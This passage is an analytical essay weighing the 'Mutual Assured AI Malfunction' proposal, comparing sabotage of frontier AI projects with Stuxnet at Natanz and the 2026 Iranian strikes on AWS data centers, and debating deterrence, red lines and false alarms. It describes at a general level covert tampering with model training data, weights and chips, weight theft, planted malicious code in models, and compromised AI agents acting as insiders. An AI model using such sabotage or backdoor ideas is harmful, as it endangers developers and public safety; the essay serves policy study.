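The best-known proposal for sabotaging AI projects is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would allow a rival to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. They say states would therefore sabotage any project that made a bid for dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

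The proposal depends on the "relative ease" of sabotaging an AI project. The threat of sabotage is mostly empty if sabotage is hard, and it might not restrain anyone even if sabotage is easy.

### The ladder of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly open attacks:

1. A state spies on the rival project to learn what it is doing and where it is vulnerable.
2. It sabotages the project covertly. Insiders or hackers tamper with the model, its training data or the manufacture of its chips, so that the finished model disappoints and nobody knows why.
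3. It attacks openly by computer, for instance against a data center's cooling or power supply.
4. It bombs data centers or the power plants that supply them.
5. It threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They compare the second step to Stuxnet, and they think bombing would probably be unnecessary. But Stuxnet took about two years to prepare, and Iran probably lost only a few months of enrichment work. If sabotaging an AI project is relatively easy, the project must be more vulnerable than Natanz was.

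### How an AI project differs from Natanz

A frontier AI project builds the most capable models of its time. It trains a model by processing vast amounts of data on thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Training produces a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves.

Nearly all of Iran's centrifuges were at Natanz, a site that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. Several American companies train frontier models, and they have data centers in many places. A developer can also divide one training run between distant sites. Microsoft, for example, has connected data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cables so that they can train a model together, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An attacker would have more sites to reach, although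 the connections between them create new weak points.

Still, the largest sites hold a great deal of computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centers has only about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. A comparison of two sites doesn't establish how computing power is distributed within either country, but an American project that depended on a site like Colossus 2 would be about as concentrated as Iran's was.

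Chips are also easier to replace than centrifuges, at least for American companies. Iran replaced about 1,000 broken machines within months, even though sanctions made some of the materials hard to buy. Amazon alone committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, mostly for new infrastructure, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Hendrycks and colleagues note that investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade. Suppose a country's computing power also doubles every year, and an attack destroys 90% of it. If the country had 1 unit before the attack and new chips keep arriving on schedule, then after *t* years it has:

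computing power = 2ᵗ − 0.9

It gets back to 1 unit after about 11 months. Two years after the attack it has 3.1 units instead of the planned 4, which puts it four to five months behind schedule. The estimate is optimistic for the defender because it assumes that chip factories keep delivering, that someone builds new halls for the chips, and that the attackers do not come back. Chinese developers would probably recover more slowly because American export controls restrict their access to the best chips.

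AI models also differ from enriched uranium in that they can be copied. Replacing lost uranium takes the same work again, but a developer can copy a model's weights to another site in hours or days, so destroying a data center does not destroy a model whose weights are stored elsewhere. The researchers also keep what they have learned about training the next one. Copying helps the attacker as well, since a spy can steal weights and leave the originals in place. Wildeford and Delaney write in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and that doing so could keep it competitive. For a state that mainly fears falling behind, theft may be more useful than sabotage.

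Natanz used the same kind of centrifuge for years, so the attackers could take their time. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang et al., 2026) points out that Stuxnet did not have to destroy particular centrifuges at a particular moment. An attacker trying to stop a training run has to act before it ends, and by the next run the developer may have changed its chips and software. The makers of fast16 had a milder form of this problem when they adapted it to several versions of the engineers' software.

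Attackers could learn some of what they need more easily than at Natanz. Many of the chips are for sale and much of the software is open source, whereas the United States needed Libya's surrendered centrifuges to test Stuxnet. AI companies also employ many people who discuss their work on ordinary phones and office software. Hendrycks and colleagues think a single zero-day in one of these would be enough to spy on most of them. But attackers couldn't easily build a copy of a frontier training cluster to rehearse on, because it would cost billions of dollars.

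Attackers also need to find out whether the sabotage worked. The IAEA reported every quarter how many centrifuges were running at Natanz. No inspector counts failed training runs, and companies have little reason to announce them, so an attacker would need a good spy inside the project to learn the result.

The United States and Israel were also far better at cyberattacks than Iran. Bahrami and colleagues find that cyberattacks have helped in past conflicts only when the attacker was much stronger than the victim. When Russia attacked Ukraine's communications and energy networks at the start of its 2022 invasion, Ukraine recovered quickly. China and the United States are much closer in skill than the United States and Iran were in 2009, so Stuxnet makes either country's chances of sabotaging the other look better than they are.

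### What a training run could lose

During training, developers regularly save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a failure. An attack therefore costs them the work done since the last undamaged copy, plus the time needed for repairs:

delay = (day the developer notices − day of the last clean copy) + days of repair

Take a training run that should last 90 days, with a copy saved every day. All the figures below are invented for illustration.

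| Attack | Last clean copy | Developer notices | Repairs | Delay | Run ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious, with quick repairs | Day 59 | Day 60 | 14 days | 15 days | Day 105 |
| Obvious, and the developer has to move to another site | Day 59 | Day 60 | 60 days | 61 days | Day 151 |
| Silent corruption, noticed during the run | Day 19 | Day 80 | 5 days | 66 days | Day 156 |
| Silent corruption, noticed in tests after the run | Day 19 | Day 120 | 5 days | 106 days | Day 196 |

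An obvious attack destroys only a day of training, and nearly all the delay comes from repairs. Silent corruption needs hardly any repairs but wastes all the work done since it began. In the last case, the developer finishes the run, spends 30 days testing a bad model and only then finds the cause, so the delay is longer than the run.

These figures assume that the developer kept the old copies and can tell which of them are clean. If it cannot, it has to start over, and the two delays from silent corruption grow to 85 and 125 days. If it never discovers the sabotage, it ends up with a weaker model and may draw the wrong lesson about its methods. The fast16 malware was meant to mislead weapons engineers in much the same way.

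The outcome therefore depends on how soon the developer notices the sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that training runs are hard to predict even without sabotage, which gives an attacker cover. NIST's draft partly supports this argument. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily, sometimes hourly, so one more fault would not stand out, just as broken centrifuges did not at Natanz. Some defective chips also produce wrong results without warning, a problem engineers call silent data corruption.

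But developers have to deal with these faults anyway, and the defenses they have built would also work against some sabotage. According to Guo and Tomlinson, developers save copies often, watch for errors and can redo only the lost part of a calculation. Google also screens its hardware and runs software checks for silent errors. Training is also partly predictable. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. A developer with a good forecast would notice if a run went badly wrong. An attacker would therefore have to keep the damage small enough to pass for bad luck, and small damage may not be worth the trouble. Stuxnet's makers, who destroyed centrifuges slowly, faced much the same constraint.

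### How much is a delay worth?

A delay of 66 days matters much more if the rival is two months ahead than if it is two years ahead. Wildeford and Delaney wrote that China was only about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025. If the United States had a lead of 180 days, it would still be 165 days ahead after the obvious attack with quick repairs, 114 days ahead after the silent corruption noticed on day 80, and 74 days ahead even in the worst case in the table.

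The developer would probably lose less than the table suggests, because its researchers would keep working while the training run was stopped and might restart it with better methods or newer chips. A country with several frontier developers is also harder to delay than any one of them. If the second-best American company is 40 days behind the best, sabotaging only the best one can set the country back by at most 40 days. To cause a longer delay, China would have to attack both.

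A state that wanted time for safety research or negotiations would care more about the delay than about who was ahead. But it too would have to stop every leading project, possibly including its own.

Each day of delay would matter more if AI progress were very fast. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research and make a decade of progress in a year. At that speed, a 66-day delay would set the developer back by nearly two years' worth of ordinary progress. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of the paper argues that such a recursion would probably take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. If so, an attack during the recursion could matter far more than one a year earlier. But the attackers would need to gain access beforehand, and a routine change to the developer's systems could remove it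 at any time.

One successful attack would rarely erase a six-month lead, so the attacker would have to strike again. The defender would learn from each attempt that came to light, as Iran did from Stuxnet. An AI developer that found sabotage would presumably search its systems, restrict access and scrutinize its employees more closely.

Suppose each successful attack causes a delay of 66 days, the first attempt has a 50% chance of success, and each attempt halves the chance of the next one. The average total delay is:

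66 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 66 days

Even an unlimited number of attempts would delay the developer, on average, no longer than one successful attack would. If the chance of success fell by only 10% with each attempt, the total delay would average 330 days, though the attacker would need a long time to make so many attempts. Sabotage can therefore hold back a determined rival only if the attacker finds new routes of attack about as fast as the defender closes the old ones.

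### How well protected are AI data centers?

Gladstone AI, an American consulting firm, warned in April 2025 that relatively cheap attacks could disable the best AI data centers for months. In a NIST draft published in July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson are more cautious about how easy an attack would be, but they write that there are no established standards, guidelines or best practices specifically for AI data center security. They add that operators often adopt new hardware and software faster than anyone can develop security procedures for them, and that the rush to buy chips has created a poorly secured supply chain.

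They also warn that trusted employees and contractors could steal or sabotage models, and they count AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, as a new kind of insider. Stuxnet's first version probably reached Natanz through a trusted engineer, and an AI company that hires quickly from around the world may struggle to spot such a person.

A company can protect its own data centers well without common standards. The draft also leaves out power and cooling systems, which NIST is covering in separate work. These systems may be the parts most like Natanz, because industrial controllers run them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace warns that disabling part of the cooling equipment can be enough to shut down a whole data center (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). Such an attack would be obvious, though, so a developer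 with good backups would lose mainly the time needed for repairs.

### The drone strikes of 2026

Iran's own drone strikes are the best evidence of what happens when a state attacks data centers. On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began their war against Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Chan (2026), *Iran’s revenge*, quotes an AWS statement that drones directly hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates and that one landed near a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and firefighting caused water damage. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three zones in AWS's Emirati region went offline. A zone is one or more data centers that AWS keeps physically separate from other zones so that they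 do not all fail together.

Kahn reports that these are believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centers. According to Haranas, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. An Iranian news agency said the Bahrain site was targeted to find out how such centers supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. News organizations had reported that the US military used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, during the strikes on Iran. Nobody outside the US government and the companies involved seems to know whether the drones interrupted that work. There is no public sign that anyone was training a frontier model at the damaged sites.

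AWS said at the time that it expected a prolonged recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took the whole region offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that on 15 September AWS announced it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones. The damage in Bahrain had exceeded what AWS's backup design could withstand. AWS was still working on the other two Emirati zones and promised its Bahraini customers an update in early 2027.

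Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* adds that cruise missiles hit the Bahrain site months after the drones did, and that Iranian state media called the site "destroyed". The other reports do not mention this attack. If it happened, it may have caused some of the permanent losses there.

AWS said that most customers had restored their work in other regions despite the damage to the buildings, using backups or data they could still reach. Chan quotes Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, as saying that Amazon generally designs its services so that losing one data center has little effect, but that losing several in one zone could leave too little capacity for all the work.

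A frontier training run would be harder to move than a bank's payment system, because it needs thousands of well-connected chips at once and few companies have that many idle. Justin Copie, whose company is an AWS partner, told Haranas that computing capacity is already scarce. But a determined enough developer could take chips from its paying customers. In the terms of the 90-day example, the strikes were obvious attacks with very long repairs, so the delay would have depended almost entirely on how soon a developer could find chips elsewhere.

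The strikes also show how little ordinary security helps against a military attack. Chan notes that data centers' guards, fences and cameras are meant to stop intruders, not missiles. Iran could reach these sites with drones because they were close by. Attacking data centers in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia would take a much larger operation and would be an act of war between nuclear powers.

### Could a project carry on anyway?

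Wildeford and Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), doubt that sabotage would reliably stop a project. They write that nuclear retaliation is almost certain to devastate its target, whereas nobody has tried the attacks that MAIM depends on. A developer could rebuild its data centers, move the training to another site, spread it over many sites or put it underground. The Iranian strikes are better evidence that a developer could move than that it could rebuild, because AWS's customers moved within months while some of the damaged buildings still had no reopening date.

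Hendrycks and colleagues had already considered underground data centers and judged them impractical. They estimated that one would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary data center, and that a project's total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, and adding many more chips later would be prohibitively difficult. Spies and hackers could still get in, and the long construction period would create more opportunities for sabotage.

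The cost of building underground looks less prohibitive now that Amazon alone spends $220 billion in a year, and the United Arab Emirates is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware. Time is a bigger problem, because a developer could lose its whole lead during several extra years of construction. Iran chose to build its Fordow plant under a mountain, but it had years to do so.

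The commenter who defended the paper replied that states can monitor and cripple any AI project that needs vast, centralized computing power, and that all current large projects do. The commenter also suggested that states might agree to keep their projects open to monitoring and sabotage by concentrating their chips and not hardening their data centers. But a government secretly seeking dominance would have the least reason to keep such an agreement.

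Delaney later collected arguments on both sides in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by IAPS. The paper counts sabotage as effective if it delays American AI development by at least six months. By that standard, no single attack in the 90-day example would be enough. Delaney still expects that a determined China could sabotage American projects "somewhat effectively even without going nuclear", because computing power is currently so centralized. Hardening or dispersing it would take time and money, and China might catch up in the meantime.

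Delaney adds that China could plant hidden malicious code in American models, or merely claim to have done so, which might make the United States afraid to use them for military work. A bare claim would take almost no effort, and events at Natanz offer some support for the idea, since Iranian engineers shut down working centrifuges to look for sabotage they could not find. But those engineers had already seen machines break. A developer whose model performed well in every test might dismiss the claim as a bluff, or spend a few weeks checking and carry on.

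### Does AI help the attacker or the defender?

Bahrami and colleagues argue that past cyberattacks had weak effects because people had to carry them out. Human experts could study only so many targets, run only so many operations at once and replace spent tools only so quickly. If AI does this work, an attacker may be able to strike again before the victim recovers from the last attack, so that even repairable damage lasts. Bahrami and colleagues propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery.

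In the earlier calculation, this would mean that the chance of success falls by 10% after each attempt instead of by half, which raised the average total delay from 66 days to 330. There is evidence that attackers are getting faster. Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time between the publication of a software flaw and its first known use in an attack has fallen steeply since 2018. They also say that AI speeds up the development of zero-day attacks. *The End of the Gray Zone?* has two employees of Dreadnode among its authors. Dreadnode builds AI hacking agents, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

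AI also speeds up recovery. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 of the flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 43 of them. A frontier developer could use such systems on its own code every day. Unlike Iran, it would often have better tools than its attacker, because the project a rival most wants to stop is presumably the one with the best AI.

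That advantage has limits. A patch protects only the computers it is installed on, and many WannaCry victims had not installed one that Microsoft had released about two months earlier. The developer's AI agents also need broad access to its systems to do this work, and an attacker who corrupted one would gain that access. Better software would not stop a disloyal engineer from misusing legitimate access, or a drone from hitting the cooling plant.

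## Would the threat of sabotage restrain an AI race or start a war?

Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) expect that if the United States and China could each seriously damage the other's AI projects, neither would make a bid for superintelligence, because the other would sabotage the attempt. Critics expect a war or a slightly slower race. Iran faced sabotage for most of two decades before anyone bombed its nuclear sites, so its record offers some evidence about all three outcomes.

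### The argument and its premises

To deter someone is to make an act look too costly or too likely to fail. The threat of sabotage can deter a bid for superintelligence only if four premises hold:

1. Each state can see when a rival's AI project becomes dangerous.
2. It can disable that project in time.
3. It will do so, despite what the rival might do in return.
4. The rival knows this in advance and would rather hold back than lose the project.

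Hendrycks and colleagues predict that great powers will threaten each other's AI projects by default, without any treaty, and recommend that governments make this standoff more stable. Delaney points out that the debate has often confused the prediction with the recommendation. Someone could believe that states will sabotage each other's AI projects and still think it a terrible idea to encourage them.

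There is little evidence for the prediction so far. No government is publicly known to have attacked an AI project to prevent superintelligence. Iran said it struck Amazon's data centers in 2026 because Amazon supported the American military. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, that Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that attitudes follow strategic realities, and that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. They add that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it, even when little is at stake. That is probably true, but agencies prepare many attacks that leaders never order.

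Delaney puts rough numbers on the prediction, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, there is a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down:

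0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = about 25%

The same figures imply about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down. That would not always mean war, since the United States might rebuild and carry on. But if these guesses are roughly right, a failed attempt at coercion is not much less likely than a successful one.

### How the premises fared in Iran

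The first premise held fairly well in Iran until 2025. An opposition group exposed Natanz before the plant was running, and inspectors then counted its centrifuges every quarter. But the inspectors were there because Iran had signed a treaty, and no treaty covers AI projects. Even with inspectors in the plant, Western intelligence services disagreed about whether Iran was still trying to build a weapon. Jason Ross Arnold's AI Frontiers commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress toward superintelligence would be harder to observe than the MAIM proposal acknowledges.

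The attackers could damage the program but could not disable it. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI development, estimates that Stuxnet affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. Abecassis has also taken part in tabletop exercises about an AI race between the United States and China, in which the two sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret and both continued at a reduced speed. Much the same happened at Natanz, except that only Iran had a program to sabotage.

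The United States and Israel were willing to sabotage Iran's nuclear program, but in 2010 Iran had no nuclear weapons and few ways to hit back. Its hackers could take American banks' websites offline, which was expensive but did not threaten anything the United States considered vital. North Korea, which could retaliate more severely, is a closer parallel to China. The United States reportedly interfered with North Korean missile tests after the country had nuclear weapons, but never bombed its nuclear sites. It had also decided against bombing them in 1994, before North Korea had tested a weapon, partly because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. The risk of serious retaliation seems to have deterred open attack but not covert sabotage.

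The fourth premise failed. Iran learned about the worm in 2010, and it more than doubled its installed centrifuges between late 2011 and the end of 2013. It also moved its 20% enrichment into Fordow, its plant under a mountain.

The sabotage of Iran's program is not quite a fair test of deterrence, because a deterrent threat comes with a condition and nobody told Iran what it had to do to make the sabotage stop. The United States would not admit to the sabotage, so it could hardly offer to end it in return for fewer centrifuges, though it did attach conditions to sanctions. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the "ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts", but the comparison does not help their case much, because a state that has to keep attacking its rival has not deterred it.

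### A threat that has to stay secret

A government can display a nuclear missile and still use it later. But if it reveals a zero-day, the target can repair the flaw, as Microsoft did with the Windows flaws that Stuxnet used. Revealing a cyberweapon to deter a rival therefore probably means losing it, while the rival has no particular reason to fear one that is kept secret.

A state can still let others know that it is good at sabotage without revealing how it would attack a particular target. Stuxnet's exposure gave the United States that reputation, and Iran had reason to suspect every foreign part it bought. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the Stanford political scientist James Fearon argues that such doubts could make rivals a little less likely to start a complex operation, because neither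 can be confident it will work if the other may have penetrated its military systems. But an AI company that has just tightened its security might not worry about what another country's hackers did years earlier.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state could also use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. The attacker would use up one flaw to show that it probably has others. The rival would then search its systems and fix whatever flaws it found. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda also from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask whether repeated sabotage would remain possible, since each side might run out of options as the other improved its defenses.

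Some threats still work after they are made public. A data center within range of a missile stays within range after everyone knows about the missile. This makes the choice of weapons difficult for MAIM, because the threats a state can reveal without weakening them are also the ones most likely to start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage can deter a developer even if the attacker can't be identified, because the developer risks losing its project whoever is responsible. This is right if the developer needs to know only that its project will probably fail. But a developer that doesn't know who attacked it can't ask what the attacker wants or negotiate an end to the attacks.

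### Why a state might race anyway

In the MIRI essay, Abecassis separates deterrence by denial, where the attempt will probably fail, from deterrence by punishment, where even success would cost more than it was worth. Sabotaging the project itself is denial. Suppose a state values sole possession of superintelligence at 100, values stopping at 0, and would lose 10 if it invested in a project that sabotage then ruined. If *p* is the chance that sabotage succeeds, racing pays on average whenever:

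(1 − *p*) × 100 − *p* × 10 > 0

That is true for any *p* below about 91%, so the saboteur has to be almost sure of success. If the saboteur also threatened wider attacks that raised the loss from 10 to 100, a 50% chance of success would be enough. Abecassis expects an effective threat would need this sort of punishment, which makes escalation much more dangerous.

This calculation may overstate how well the threat of sabotage deters racing. In an earlier RAND commentary, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr objected that a state loses about as much by stopping its own project as by having a rival destroy it. If stopping also means a loss of 10, racing is the better choice at any *p* below 1.

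Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every racer. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection, which leaves less for research. It might also avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. And if it hardens its sites and refuses to talk, others will learn that it is hostile. The first two effects seem likely, but the third is less convincing because a state can have other reasons to harden its sites. Iran had good reason to put centrifuges under a mountain whether or not it wanted a bomb, and an AI developer needs protection from ordinary thieves.

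A state would have more reason to stop if its rival had verifiably stopped too, because it would avoid both losing its own project to sabotage and facing the danger of the rival's. That would require an agreement as well as a threat.

### Where to draw the line

AI improves gradually, so it is hard to say when a project becomes dangerous enough to attack. Abecassis worries about "salami slicing", in which a developer advances in steps too small for any one of them to justify a response. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research, or intelligence recursion, as the red line. They also say that a vague line can still work. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, but potential attackers still seem reluctant to test that threshold.

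In September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a very clear red line at the UN, saying that Iran must not finish enriching enough medium-level uranium for a weapon. That meant roughly 240 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20%. Iran kept enriching to 20% but converted some of the gas into another form, and its stock of the gas stayed below the limit until the interim agreement of November 2013. Iran never said it was respecting the line, but it appears to have done so. However, Israel was threatening an air strike rather than sabotage, and inspectors were weighing the uranium.

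AI research has no comparable weight at which to draw the line, so Abecassis would move it much earlier, to chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can observe. This would be easier to enforce but would also rule out a lot of useful and fairly harmless AI.

### Hidden projects and false alarms

Barnett and Scher say that the standoff would be stable only if states could detect a dangerous project and respond faster than anyone could complete one in secret:

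time to notice + time to decide + time to attack < time to finish the project

Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to respond. Abecassis thinks the process might be too fast for anyone to identify and stop. Even with months of warning, an attacker would already need to have access to the rival's systems. A developer that discovered the intruders might not be able to tell whether they meant to spy or to destroy the project.

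False alarms are a further danger. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance each year of starting a secret bid for superintelligence, and intelligence agencies would catch 80% of such bids. Suppose they also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. They would raise a correct alarm in 4% of years and a false one in 9.5%, so about 70% of alarms would be wrong. These figures are invented, but they show why even fairly good intelligence may be a poor basis for an attack when such bids are rare. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how a state might fire missiles at a data center because it wrongly believed a rival was training its most advanced system there.

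Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any AI race dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposal includes inspections to improve visibility. They have a point, but a government committed to sabotage is more likely to act on a mistaken report. Abecassis also finds the argument for inspections circular. States are supposed to secure inspections by threatening to attack dangerous projects, but they can't tell which projects are dangerous without inspections.

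### The pressure to strike early

If superintelligence would let its owner block any attack, a state has to strike before its opponent builds it, whenever that is. In an earlier commentary that Mazarr quotes, the RAND researchers warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's research almost to the point of paranoia.

Israel had a similar fear about Iran. In early 2012 Defense Minister Ehud Barak warned that Iran would soon enter a "zone of immunity", because Israeli bombs could not reach centrifuges deep inside Fordow. Israel did not attack for another 13 years. But it had some reassurance that Chinese or American leaders might lack, since its closest ally had bombs that could reach Fordow. American aircraft dropped them there in June 2025.

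*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government after the imagined arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a large advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response that skipped the government's usual procedures. In a real crisis, those procedures might catch a false alarm.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, no matter what the other does. Here, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other. The model supports the prediction that states will attempt sabotage, but it gives less support to the hope that mutual sabotage would be a good outcome.

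Other RAND research is more reassuring about war. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives a framework for judging when AGI might lead a state to attack. Another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that such a war is unlikely in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from getting one. If so, MAIM focuses on the less likely of the two attacks.

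### If only missiles are left

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect AI projects to become better protected, perhaps by using large numbers of AI systems to fix software flaws. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, MAIM would depend on missiles alone, which they call dangerously unstable. Iran's case partly fits this pattern. Iran kept enriching uranium after the sabotage, and in 2025 the United States dropped 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow.

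The proposed remedy is for states to leave their AI projects somewhat exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. Delaney adds that a government that wanted MAIM to work could build its data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and forgo the highest level of cybersecurity. Barnett and Scher describe the goal as security that keeps out terrorists but lets rival governments look in and, if necessary, interfere.

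It is hard to see how an engineer could leave a model open to sabotage by a rival without also exposing it to other attackers and to theft. A software flaw works for anyone who finds it, and a state that can get in to sabotage a model can probably also steal it. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller observes that a country cannot maximize both its protection against attack and the vulnerability that would reassure its rival. A government that had to choose would probably choose protection, especially if it thought it was ahead.

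### Reprisal by a nuclear power

Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM is meant to stop a project beforehand, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation afterward. Mazarr thinks this reverses the logic of the Cold War, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, while MAIM requires each side to be ready to strike first.

The United States and China can also deter each other from sabotage. Mueller thinks nuclear and conventional forces would do much to discourage a large attack on either country's AI industry. Small or deniable attacks are much harder to deter because the victim may not know whom to punish, but they also tend to do less damage. The most likely result may therefore be sabotage too small to provoke retaliation or stop the race. The threat of retaliation in kind might also fail to deter a state that was losing the race, because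 it could be happy to lose its own AI projects if the leader lost its projects too.

Nobody knows how large an attack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. In June 2025 Ukraine used smuggled drones to hit bomber bases deep inside Russia, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. So an attack on a nuclear power's territory does not automatically lead to nuclear war. But the two countries had already been fighting for more than three years, and an American or Chinese strike in peacetime would be a much greater shock.

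Fearon questions the fear that would drive such a strike, arguing that AGI is unlikely to find and destroy every submarine and mobile launcher, and that no government could rehearse an attack on them under real conditions. A country with a well-protected nuclear arsenal could therefore survive losing the AI race and would have less reason to start a war over it. Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Leaders would have to act before anyone knew who was right, and Mueller points out that their beliefs would matter more than the facts.

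An AI race without MAIM could also lead to nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they can't determine whether a race or a deterrence regime would be more dangerous. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high both under mutual threats of sabotage and under an American national project to win the race. They rate it as low only if states agree on ways to halt dangerous AI.

### Resilience or verified limits

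Several RAND researchers would drop the threats. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each disperses and protects its own. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, so neither side would face a single moment when it had to strike or submit. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes making the US AI industry resilient enough to discourage attack. The strategy is explicitly not meant to restrict the pace of AI, so it is a poor answer for anyone whose main worry is that a developer will lose control of its own system.

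Barnett and Scher would rather build what they call an Off Switch, the technical and legal means for countries to halt dangerous AI development together. Governments would monitor the chips and data centers that large projects need. They could also dismantle some of them, so that breaking an agreement would take longer and others would have more time to react. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that traditional arms control can work for AI. Military and civilian systems are often identical, so inspectors would have to see a country's commercial and military secrets.

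Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a way to support verification. They argue that wary states will accept inspections only under pressure, and that the threat of sabotage provides that pressure. Iran has experienced both sabotage and inspections, so its case is a useful check on this claim.

### Did sabotage help the talks with Iran?

The argument that Stuxnet had a restraining effect rests mostly on delay. If it slowed the growth of the Natanz enrichment plant by about a year, Iran had fewer centrifuges when serious talks began, and Israel had a little less reason to bomb the plant before then. American officials wanted the sabotage to do both.

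Other causes of the agreement are much easier to identify. Western sanctions roughly halved Iran's oil exports between 2011 and 2013. American and Iranian officials were already meeting secretly in Oman when Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidency in June 2013 after promising to get sanctions lifted. The United States also accepted that Iran would keep some enrichment. Iran could see how to end the sanctions and what it would get in return, but the sabotage came with no such offer.

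An annex to the 2015 agreement offered Iran training to protect its nuclear sites against threats "including sabotage". To restrain Iran, the parties relied on inspectors and on limits to its nuclear program, rather than on keeping it vulnerable to sabotage. By American estimates, the limits lengthened the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Barnett and Scher recommend a similar approach for AI.

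### What sabotage did to inspections

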